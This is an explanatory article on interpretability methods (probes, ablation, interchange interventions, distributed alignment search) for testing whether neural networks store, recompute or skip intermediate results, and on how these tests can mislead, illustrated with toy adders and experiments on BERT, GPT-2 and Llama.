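# When small neural networks store intermediate results, and when they recompute or skip them

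## What it means to store, recompute and use an intermediate result

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through many small numerical steps, and training, rather than a programmer, determines those steps. An *intermediate result* is a quantity that lies between input and output in some way of solving a task. For example, someone adding 4, 5 and 3 in their head usually gets to 9 first, and a program that follows a chess game from a list of moves has to work out where the pieces are. A trained network may compute an intermediate result once and keep it for later steps, recompute it each time, or reach the answer without it. Researchers study this mostly in small networks, where they can read and overwrite every number inside. One simple guess is that networks keep the results that take a lot of computation and recompute or skip those that take little.

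### Networks and training

A neural network is made of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and usually passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the previous one. The *weights* used in the sums are fixed after training. The numbers the neurons output are called *activations*, and they change with the network's input.

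Training works by gradient descent. An algorithm measures the error of the output on a batch of examples (the *loss*), calculates which small change to each weight would lower it, moves all the weights a little in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. In the ordinary setup, the loss contains no term for the steps that lead to the output.

Two designs for handling sequences recur in the experiments. A *recurrent network* reads one item at a time and carries a vector of fixed size, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Any information about earlier items that is used later has to be in that vector. A *transformer*, the design behind current language models, gives every position in the sequence its own vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Attention* moves information between positions: at each layer, a position takes a weighted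 average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the content. In language models attention is causal, so a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can therefore go back to the original inputs, within the length of text it can handle.

### Three ways to add three digits

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the toy example of a network that receives three digits, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. The network could work in two steps, with one neuron holding a + b and a later step adding c. Alternatively, a single neuron with weight 1 on each digit could compute a + b + c at once, in which case no neuron holds a + b.

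A network can recompute a + b only if it uses the sum twice. Suppose it must output both a + b + c and a + b − c. It could store a + b in one neuron that feeds both outputs, or recompute it in two separate neurons, one for each output. It could also skip the sum and have the outputs read the digits directly, with weights 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, −1. All three networks give the same answers on every input, so comparing their answers can't distinguish them.

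People also speak of networks storing facts, such as the capital of France, by which they mean that the facts are in the weights. A network could learn to add three digits that way too, since there are only 1,000 combinations and a large enough network can memorise the answer to each. Those answers would be in the weights before any input arrived. A stored intermediate result, such as the sum 3 when the input begins with 1 and 2, appears in the activations and is gone when the next input comes.

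### Four claims that come apart

Four claims about a quantity like a + b are easily confused. The quantity is *decodable* if a separately trained predictor, called a probe, can recover it from the activations. It is *stored* if the network computes it once and holds it in activations that later computation reads. It is *causally used* if changing the represented value changes the output in the way a change in that quantity should. The fourth claim is that the network stores the quantity *because* recomputing it would take a lot of computation, which is a claim about why training produced this network rather than another.

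The usual probe is linear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives its form as

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

where h is the vector of activations at some layer, W and b are numbers that the probe learns, and g turns the score into a prediction. Now take a layer that merely carries the digits a and b in two separate neurons. A linear probe with weight 1 on each reads off a + b perfectly, though the network never added anything. The probe did the adding. With a more powerful probe the problem gets worse, since any activations that determine a and b also determine everything anyone could calculate from them. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, therefore separate information that is merely present from information in a usable format. Their example is the retina: its signals contain the identity of the object in view, but it takes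 a good deal of further processing before a simple readout could extract it.

Even a result that the network really does compute may go nowhere. In an appendix, Geiger and colleagues build an adder with three hidden neurons, which hold a + b, a + b + c, and c. The output neuron gives them weights 0, 1 and 0. The first neuron contains a + b exactly, a probe finds it without error, and no later step reads it. By the definition above it is decodable and not stored. Now change only the output weights, to 1, 0 and 1, so that the network adds a + b to c:

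| | a + b | a + b + c | c | Output on 1, 2, 3 | Output after overwriting a + b with 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations on 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | | |
| Output weights, original network | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Output weights, altered network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 12 |

The 9 is the first neuron's value on the input 4, 5, 6. Copying activity from the run on one input into the run on another is called an *interchange intervention*. Here it reveals a difference between the two networks that no probe of the hidden neurons could find, because their hidden activations are identical on every input.

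Trained networks show the same gap. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the positions covering the objects, yet swapping the activity there no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from those positions, but swaps there flipped the prediction. The middle-layer result doesn't establish that the count itself affected the prediction, because each swap also moved any other information at that position.

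Storage and use are more closely related, because a value counts as stored only if something reads it. But reading a value may not affect the output. For example, we could add a layer to the original adder in which two neurons each copy a + b, and have the output add one copy and subtract the other. Later computation would then read a + b twice, but the copies would always cancel, and the answer would still come from the neuron that holds the full sum.

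The definition of use also requires that changing an intermediate result have the *right* effect on the output. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require that an internal state be able to misrepresent. Their example is a small circuit that takes two pairs of items and reports whether the pairs have the same relation (both matching or both differing). If an experimenter sets the variable for the second pair to "different" when its items match, the circuit should answer as if they differed. The 12 in the table is an error of this kind, because it is the correct sum for a wrong value of a + b. Showing only that disturbing a value garbles the output is a much weaker test.

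Their paper also contains a hand-built network that shows why "held in activations" can't mean "held in one neuron". Two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). The first pair of items matches exactly when these neurons have equal values, so the two neurons together represent whether the pair matches, and neither does so alone.

A network can use a result without storing it, as in the version with two separate neurons for a + b. Overwriting one of those neurons changes only one output, whereas overwriting a stored a + b would change both.

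The altered adder stores a + b and uses it, but this can't be explained by a saving in computation, since the neuron next to it already holds the complete answer. Both settings of the output weights have zero loss on every input, as does any blend of them, because the weights t, 1 − t and t give the correct sum for any number t. Gradient descent stops changing the weights once it reaches any of these settings, so the final weights depend on the starting ones. A network with t between 0 and 1 depends partly on a + b.

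In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) further trained GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. They then used interchange interventions at each layer to look for the three numbers, each of the three possible partial sums, and the total. Through layer 4 they could locate the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 they could find only the total. The transition between these layers was gradual, and swapping a partial sum there gave the predicted answer for some inputs but not others. The sum of the first two numbers did best among the partial sums, probably because causal attention lets the network use the first number, but not the third, when it processes the second. But no layer represented even that sum cleanly, so the textbook algorithm of adding two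 numbers and then adding the third describes this network poorly. This is only one network, and it had learned from a great deal of text before it saw the task, so the result can't show what training from scratch would produce.

### What "cost" can mean

On an ordinary computer, we mostly measure how demanding a computation is by the time it takes. *PonderNet* (2021) notes, for example, that adding two numbers is faster than dividing them, whatever the size of the input. This measure doesn't apply inside a network with a fixed number of layers, because every neuron computes its sum on every input, even if its output weight is zero, and the loss doesn't penalize that computation.

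Designers can penalise a network for using more computation steps. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a recurrent network determine how many steps to take on each input. Without a limit, such a network tends to "ponder" for as long as possible, because more steps help it avoid errors. Graves therefore added a time penalty to the loss, and found that the network's behaviour was quite sensitive to the penalty's size. *PonderNet*, a later design, drops the explicit pressure to use fewer steps and instead rewards exploration of different step counts. Most of the networks that researchers test for stored results have neither mechanism, so extra computation is a disadvantage for them only if it uses a scarce resource.

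Layers and neurons are the easiest to put numbers on. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, study a family of tasks that includes addition with wrap-around, where only the last digit counts and 7 + 5 gives 2. The wrap-around changes the problem completely. For the plain sum, one neuron can take in any number of digits. For the wrapped sum, Marchetti and colleagues prove that no purely linear network can produce the answer. Their networks learn features related to angles on a circle, and adding angles comes down to multiplying features. A network with one hidden layer has to build those products out of sums and powers:

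$$z_1 z_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(z_1+z_2)^2 - (z_1-z_2)^2\right]$$

$$z_1 z_2 z_3 = \tfrac{1}{24}\left[(z_1+z_2+z_3)^3 - (z_1+z_2-z_3)^3 - (z_1-z_2+z_3)^3 - (-z_1+z_2+z_3)^3\right]$$

Each power is the work of one neuron, and most of the neurons are there to cancel terms that the others produce along the way. A product of two factors takes two powers, a product of three takes four, and the number doubles with each further factor. For k numbers that wrap around at p, the width that suffices for an exact solution comes to

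$$(k+1)\,2^{k-1}\lfloor p/2 \rfloor$$

With p = 10, that is 30 neurons for two digits, 80 for three and 28,160 for ten. Across 2,205 training runs, the width needed grew in line with the formula, though somewhat narrower networks often got close with partial solutions.

Using intermediate results avoids the explosion in the number of neurons. A recurrent network can combine its running total with the next digit, and the same construction needs only 30 neurons for a sequence of any length. A deep network can add the digits in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, so it can add eight digits in three layers. Marchetti and colleagues show that these solutions exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. Their evidence that it does is only partial, and comes from trained recurrent networks whose weights have roughly the predicted structure.

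These figures show the resources needed to skip the intermediate results. The resources needed to recompute them depend on the architecture. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it can recompute a result at each position without additional weights. Each recomputation still takes layers, because a step that depends on another has to come after it, and a position that uses six layers to recover the running total has six fewer for everything else. Recomputing also takes attention, because the weights of an attention average sum to one, and a position that rereads fifty earlier inputs at once gets only a small share of each. Reading a total that an earlier position has already computed would save both layers and attention, provided that training leads the earlier position to compute something useful only later (*pre-caching*).

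Training time is the last scarce resource. The one-hidden-layer networks in the wrap-around study, which started from very small weights, learn one component of the solution at a time, with long plateaus in the loss between sudden drops. A solution that needs little computation to run may take a long time to find, and if a less efficient one reduces the loss first, there may be too little error left to move training toward a better one.

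### The hypothesis

Suppose two intermediate results play the same part in a task, in the same architecture and under the same training, but one takes more layers, neurons or attention to derive. The economic guess is that trained networks will more often store and use that one, and more often recompute or skip the other.

Several findings would be evidence against the hypothesis. Networks might regularly store and use results that a single neuron could compute when needed. They might repeat a long computation at every position when an earlier position could have passed on the result. Or an experimenter might steadily increase the computation a result requires and see no change in how often networks store it. If storage depended on the training signal even when the required computation stayed fixed, the hypothesis could still be true, but the amount of computation would be only a minor factor.

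A probe result can't settle these predictions, because they all concern storage and use. How hard a step is to compute must also be measured independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain, for example by finding the smallest network that can learn the step in isolation. Otherwise, any stored result could be called hard to compute just because the network stored it. Some tasks can't test the predictions because they force the network to store a result. For example, a recurrent network that has to report a running total can't go back to earlier inputs, so it will carry some form of the total however easy the addition is.

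## How an intervention tests whether a representation is used

### What probes leave open

The adder with an unread a + b was built by hand, but trained networks also often keep information they have no use for. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small recurrent networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense couldn't help them with the task. Others saw the same amount of ordinary data. They then probed both groups for the tense of new sentences, where guessing gives 50%. For one of the network designs, the probe scored 82.8% on the networks trained only on the past tense and 82.9% on the others.

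Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors instead, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal. In a simpler test, the network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and half of the strings contained a c at a random place. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. When Ravichander and colleagues gave the network a smaller hidden state, probe accuracy dropped while task accuracy stayed about the same, so what a probe finds depends partly on the network's spare capacity.

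Another approach is to remove the information and see what breaks. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then projected the activations so that the probe's weights W gave zero on all of them:

$$W P h = 0$$

Here h is the vector of activations and P is the projection. They trained a new probe on the projected vectors, projected again, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the resulting vectors to BERT's word-prediction step. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions.

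| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

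A probe could easily find the starts of phrases in BERT's vectors, but removing that information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important to BERT, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Removing information about these relations took out 738 of the vectors' 768 dimensions, which leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions instead did almost as much damage.

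The result for phrases also has limits. In these runs, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 for removing random directions. They also removed the information only just before the final prediction, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries.

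A more recent experiment looked at which layers matter. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, generated 28 dialogues in which Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer language model, played both speakers. Each speaker had one of four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, and never stated it. A probe for the partner's level did best at layer 8, with an accuracy of 0.79 where chance is 0.25, and was close to chance by layer 40. Okamoto and Sarti then took pairs of dialogues that differed in one speaker's level. They added the difference in activity between the source dialogue and the target dialogue to the target run at layer L, and measured

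$$E(L) = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{target}}}$$

where each p is the confidence of a last-layer probe that the partner has the source's level. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36, and above 0.90 from layer 40 on.

The late-layer figures are hard to interpret. The patch adds the whole difference between the source and target activations, so it transfers everything that differs between the two dialogues, including expertise. The effect was also measured with a probe, although late patches did change about a third of the five most likely next words. The near-zero effect at layer 8 is more convincing, because even transferring the whole difference there did almost nothing. But the patch covered only one position, just before the model's next turn, and later layers may have overwritten it with information from the rest of the dialogue.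 The experiment can't distinguish this kind of recomputation from a network that doesn't use expertise at all. It also covers only one model.

### From ablation to interchange

Amnesic probing is a form of *ablation*. In the simplest kind of ablation, an experimenter sets some neurons to zero, or to their average over many inputs, and looks at how the output changes. The altered adder from the previous section adds a neuron holding a + b to a neuron holding c. On the input 1, 2, 3, setting the first neuron to zero changes the output from 6 to 3. Setting it to its average over all pairs of digits, which is 9, changes the output to 12.

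The output therefore depends on that neuron. But 0 and 9 are both ordinary values for the neuron, so each ablation replaces the right sum with a wrong one instead of removing it. In this adder, we could tell that the neuron held a + b, because zeroing it lowers the output by exactly that amount on every input. Most networks choose among words or labels, so an ablation mainly shows whether the answer is still right. A wrong answer could mean that the network now has the wrong sum, or that the ablation broke something else.

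An interchange intervention makes a sharper prediction. To test whether some site in a network (a neuron, or a group of neurons) carries a + b, an experimenter does the following:

1. Run the network on a *base* input, 1, 2, 3. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a *source* input, 4, 5, 6, and record the activity at the site.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the site with the recorded activity and let all later computation proceed as usual.
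4. Make the same change in the hypothesised algorithm. It adds 3 to the first sum, which is now 4 + 5, and gives 12.
5. Compare the two outputs.

An output of 12 fits the hypothesis, but these inputs don't distinguish it from some rival hypotheses. Each source digit is 3 higher than the corresponding base digit, so a site that carried b + c would also give 12. A source of 2, 4, 7 works better because its digits are higher than the base digits by 1, 2 and 4, and every combination of those differences has a different total.

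| What the site carries | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 2, 4, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 7 |
| b | 9 | 8 |
| c | 9 | 10 |
| a + b, or a and b separately | 12 | 9 |
| a + c, or a and c separately | 12 | 11 |
| b + c, or b and c separately | 12 | 12 |
| The full sum, or all three digits | 15 | 13 |

An output of 6 can occur even if the site holds a + b, because later steps may not use it, as in the original adder, or the network may rely on another copy. An output of 13 suggests that the site comes either so late that the network has already added everything up, or so early that the site still holds all the inputs. Outputs can also fall between the values in the rows. For the adders in the previous section that depend on a + b only to a degree t, the second source gives 6 + 3t, or 7.5 when t is one half. The first source would then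 give 9, the same output as from a site that carries a single digit.

We also can't tell from the table whether a site carries a and b separately or carries their sum, because both give the same outputs whatever source we choose. If it carries them separately, the network has only passed the digits along and adds them later.

### Scoring many swaps

One correct prediction could be luck, so experimenters try many pairs of inputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

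$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{\text{swap}}(b,s) = H_{\text{swap}}(b,s)\,\big]$$

D is the set of pairs of base b and source s, N is the network, H is the algorithm, and the bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

The theory behind this score is *causal abstraction*, which spells out when an algorithm is a correct simplified description of a network. In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues state the condition as

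$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

L is the low-level system, here the network, and i is a change made to it. The function ω translates that change into a change to the algorithm H, and τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Changing the network, running it and translating the result should give the same values as translating the change first and then running the algorithm. Agreement on ordinary inputs is a special case of this requirement.

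Real networks rarely meet the condition exactly, and a middling IIA can mean very little. Suppose the output is yes or no, and the algorithm predicts that half of the swaps leave the answer unchanged. If the network always answers correctly, a site that has no effect on the output will score 50%. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues paid special attention in 2021 to swaps that should change the answer. They had trained BERT to judge the logical relation between two artificial sentences, such as whether the first contradicts the second. They hypothesized that BERT works out the relation between the objects of the two sentences and then uses it for the final answer. They swapped activity in both directions between every pair of 1,000 examples. Probes found the relation at nearly all the sites tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. The best site was in the fourth layer,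 at the adjective of the first sentence's object, and even there the hypothesis held for only a subset of the examples.

### Searching for directions instead of neurons

So far the site has been a neuron or a group of neurons. Training gives a network no reason to put each quantity in its own neuron. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that takes two inputs p and q, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. Its two hidden neurons are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

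$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

The network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. To test whether h₁ carries p, we copy its value from the source input 1, 1 into the run on the base input 0, 1. The neurons are −0.34 and 0.94 on the base and 0.60 and 1.28 on the source, so the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the network answers "false". If h₁ carried p, the copy would have changed p to 1 while q stayed at 1, and the answer would have been "true". The test fails even though the network keeps p and q distinct, because each is stored along a direction that involves both neurons. Rotating the pair back by 20 degrees gives 0, 1 for the base and 1, 1 for the source. If we replace the base's first number with the source's and then restore the rotation, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network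 answers "true".

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically. For one source, its intervention replaces the activations h with

$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(I - P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

R is the rotation. P keeps the k dimensions that are supposed to carry the variable and sets the rest to zero, and I − P does the reverse. Read from right to left, the formula rotates both vectors, takes the chosen dimensions from the source and the others from the base, and rotates the result back so that the rest of the network can use it.

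To find the rotation R, an experimenter collects pairs of inputs and computes the output that the algorithm predicts for each swap. R starts random, and gradient descent adjusts it to bring the network's output after each swap closer to the prediction. The network's weights stay fixed, so only the choice of directions changes.

The experimenter still has to choose the layer and the number of dimensions. A variant called Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number of dimensions along with the rotation. Because the search optimises IIA, the final IIA should be measured on pairs that weren't used in the search, as in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025). Even then, a flexible search can find directions that control the output but that the network doesn't normally use, which the next section discusses.

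DAS can also distinguish a stored result from the stored values used to compute it. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The natural intermediate result is whether the first word implies the second. DAS found 256 dimensions in layer 9 that carried this result with an IIA of 100%. They then learned a second rotation within those dimensions to find the identity of the first word alone, and its IIA was 98%. So the dimensions held both words, and BERT had not yet reduced them to a single yes or no. When they ran the same check on a network that compares pairs of objects, they found no such stored values.

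Given the result of the second rotation, BERT is better described as keeping the inputs and deriving the relation between the words later. This matters a great deal for the economic hypothesis, because without the second rotation the experiment would have counted as strong evidence that BERT computes the relation by layer 9 and keeps it.

### A shared test for finding variables

Researchers usually choose their own networks, tasks and scoring rules, which makes methods hard to compare. *MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, part of which tests how well a method can locate a given variable in a language model. The method must select a site in the model and a set of features there, such as directions found by DAS. For most tasks, the score is IIA.

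One of the variables is the carried 1 in two-digit addition. In 17 + 25 the units add up to 12, so there is a carry, while 30 + 47 has none. If some features hold the carry, copying their values from the second problem into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. In its best layer, DAS reached 65% on Llama-3.1 8B. On the smaller Gemma-2 2B it reached only 35%, while three methods that selected from existing features reached 43 or 44%. The scores alone don't show whether these models add without a carry or hold it in a form that the methods missed.

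Scores were much higher for multiple-choice science questions. The hypothesis was that a model first works out which of the four options is right and then looks up its letter. To separate the two steps, the benchmark uses sources in which the right option's position and the letters differ from the base's. Suppose the right option is fourth in the base and second in the source. Moving the source's position into the base should give the letter of the base's second option, while moving the answer letter should give the letter of the source's right option. In the best layers, DAS scored 88% on Gemma and 84% on Llama for the position, and 94% and 99% for the answer letter.

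Low scores may be partly due to the tools. In a later open competition on the same benchmark, one team achieved significant gains with two methods that used low-dimensional and non-linear maps instead of a plain rotation (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

### Necessary, sufficient, or both

An ablation tests whether activity at a site is *necessary*, meaning that the network does worse without it. An interchange intervention tests whether changing the activity at that site is *sufficient* to change the output as predicted. The two tests can give different results when the network stores copies of the same information at more than one site.

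An adder might have two neurons that both hold a + b, and add c to the larger of the two values. When the input is 1, 2, 3, setting one neuron to zero doesn't change the output, because the other still holds 3, so neither neuron is necessary. But if we copy in the 6 that the neuron holds on the source 2, 4, 7, the output changes from 6 to 9, as predicted. So each neuron is sufficient, at least for this swap. If the source's first two digits were 0 and 1, the copied value would be 1, which is smaller than the other neuron's 3, and the output would stay at 6. An experimenter who tried only that source would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the neuron.

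If the adder instead takes half of each neuron's value, setting one neuron to zero lowers the output from 6 to 4.5, so both are necessary. Copying a 6 into one neuron raises the output only to 7.5, so neither is sufficient alone. Only an intervention on both neurons at once gives the right answer in both designs, which is one reason to test groups of neurons and directions as well as single neurons.

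Sufficiency also has a stricter sense, in which the parts under study are enough to produce the answer on their own. As Arad and colleagues describe the benchmark's test of whole circuits, the experimenter leaves the proposed circuit alone and replaces everything outside it with activity from another input. The circuit passes if the answers hardly change. By this standard, the a + b neuron of the altered adder isn't sufficient because the answer also needs c, but the neurons for a + b and c are sufficient together.

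### Showing that a value is stored

Everything described so far could happen in a network that computes a value and uses it immediately. To show that the network stores the value, the experiment has to separate the place where the value is computed from the places where it is used.

In the two-output adder from the previous section, the outputs are the places that read, and overwriting a stored a + b changes both. In a transformer, computing and reading can happen at different positions. Suppose a network reads 1, 2, 3, 4 and outputs the running total at each position, so its outputs are 1, 3, 6 and 10. A source that begins with 2, 4 has a total of 6 at its second position. We copy the residual stream at that position into the base run, after some layer, and leave all other positions alone. The output at the second position may well change from 3 to 6, but that shows only that the network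 uses the total on the spot. The evidence about storage comes from the later outputs:

| Third output | Fourth output | What the later positions do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 13 | Use the total from the second position |
| 8 | 12 | Take only the digit from the second position and add again |
| 6 | 10 | Take nothing from the second position after this layer |
| 9 | 10 | The third uses the total, the fourth adds the digits again |

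The first row is evidence for storage only if the second position holds the total and not just the two digits, so it needs the same check as the BERT experiment with word pairs. The row also doesn't show how the total reached the fourth position. The fourth position could have read it directly from the second, or from the third, which had already updated it. We can test this by repeating the swap while holding the third position's activity at its values from the untouched base run. If the fourth output is then 13, the total was read directly from the second position, and if it is 10, the total came through the third.

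The result also depends on which layer we patch. If we patch too early, before the second position has combined the digits, we move only the digit, and the later outputs are 8 and 12. If we patch too late, the later positions have already read the information they use, and the outputs stay at 6 and 10. The swap can give 9 and 13 only at the layers in between. A single patch that has no effect is therefore weak evidence against storage, and the experimenter has to repeat the patch at each layer.

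In a recurrent network, the equivalent test is to patch the hidden state between two steps and observe the outputs of later steps. When a language model writes out its running total, each number it writes becomes part of the input for the next step. A later answer may then follow the patched value only because that value appears in the text the model wrote. To rule this out, the experimenter has to keep the written numbers the same as in the base run and change only the activations.

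## How intervention tests can give the wrong answer

A swap can give the predicted output even in a network that never uses the quantity under test. This false positive makes the network seem to store more intermediate results than it does. A swap can also fail to give the predicted output in a network that does use the quantity, and this false negative makes the network seem to recompute or skip more results than it does. Either error could distort the evidence on whether the amount of computation required determines what a network stores.

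### Searches that can fit anything

DAS searches only among rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map φ, with the inverse φ⁻¹ turning the coordinates back into activations after the swap. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions and with φ unrestricted, for any network and any algorithm for the same task, some φ matches the two perfectly.

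The three-digit adder shows how the proof works. Suppose the network picks its answer from the 28 possible totals, and we want to "find" b + c in some layer, whether or not the network uses it.

1. Choose φ so that each coordinate has a different value for every input. Any single coordinate then identifies all three digits, and therefore b + c.
2. Copy the first coordinate from the source 2, 4, 7 into the run on the base 1, 2, 3. The first coordinate now comes from one input and the rest from another, a combination that no ordinary input produces.
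3. Because this combination never occurs naturally, we are free to decide which activations φ⁻¹ turns it into. Choose activations for which the network answers 12, as the b + c algorithm predicts.

If we wanted to find a + b instead, we would choose activations for which the network answers 9. In general, we pick φ so that

$$N\big(\phi^{-1}(z_1^{\text{source}},\, z_2^{\text{base}})\big) = H_{\text{swap}}(\text{base},\text{source})$$

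where z₁ is the swapped coordinate and z₂ stands for all the others. The right-hand side is the algorithm's answer, which we have built into φ, so the test succeeds however the network works.

Step 1 requires different inputs to produce different activations in every layer. Step 3 requires each layer to have, for every possible answer, activations that lead to it. The set of inputs must also be countable, as the set of text strings is, so that there are only countably many swaps to handle. Activations are real numbers, so each answer has uncountably many candidate activations. The remaining assumptions are that the network has enough neurons in the right layers to match the algorithm's variables, and that it already solves the task. The second is needed because, when there is no swap, φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the network gives its own answer.

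The assumption behind step 1 excludes networks that discard their inputs after computing a result. If a layer held only a + b and c, its activations would be the same for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, so no map could recover b + c, which is 5 in the first case and 4 in the second. But trained networks rarely discard information so completely. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activations in the small networks they studied, and under the theorem φ can use differences of any size.

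In practice φ has to be learned from examples, which they showed is feasible. They used sentences like "After Mary and John arrived, John handed a book to", which should end with "Mary". The hypothesised algorithm checks whether the giver was the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. With a small reversible neural network as φ, the IIA reached 100% on untrained language models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the result goes beyond what the theorem covers.

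If φ is limited to rotations, a network can fail the test again, because the swap formula then determines where the patched activations go. In a model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout training, while rotations came close to that only once the model was fully trained. In a small network that compared pairs of objects, rotations scored much lower in the third layer than in the first two. The flexible map scored near the maximum in all three layers, which hid this difference.

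Rotations may also have learned part of the task, since they sometimes scored higher than the language model's own accuracy. A better sign of overfitting was that the flexible map's IIA was low when the test sentences contained names φ hadn't seen in training.

### Patching a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a way for even a single direction to mislead. Take a network that should output its input x, and look at two of its neurons. The first, h₁, holds x, but no later step reads it. The second, h₂, is always 0, though the output would change if it weren't. The answer comes from a third neuron, h₃, which also holds x:

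$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

In the plane of the first two neurons, the activations are (1, 0) on the base x = 1 and (5, 0) on the source x = 5. Now patch along the diagonal, the direction (1, 1)/√2. The source lies 4/√2 further along the diagonal than the base, so the patched activations are

$$(1,0) + \tfrac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1) = (3,2)$$

With h₃ still at 1, the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the diagonal carried x. Yet neither h₁ nor h₂ contributes to the answer on any ordinary input. Patching h₁ alone leaves the output at 1 because nothing reads h₁, and patching h₂ alone does the same because h₂ is 0 in both runs. Patching the diagonal changes the output because it turns a difference in h₁ into a change in h₂.

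Transformers have plenty of room for this. Besides attention, each layer contains a block of neurons called an MLP. In GPT-2 small each block has 3,072 neurons, which write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity affect nothing later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the task with two names to find a direction for the order of the names in the MLP of layer 8, where earlier work had found no significant contribution to the task. They compared it with a direction in the residual stream:

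| What they patched | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The preference is a difference in log-odds, and a drop above 100% means the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. Patching the whole MLP didn't weaken the preference, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of it. The direction could be one of two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because their results suggest that directions with this effect exist in almost every MLP between two parts of a network that communicate.

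In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that DAS found nothing in the MLP, because in their own run its IIA was 4% there and about 70% in the residual stream. They also point out that the model's preference for its original answer can fall by half without changing any answers. This is a good defence of DAS when IIA is the measure of success. But as Makelov and colleagues note, several components often contribute to one signal, and three directions that each removed half of the original preference would together reverse it.

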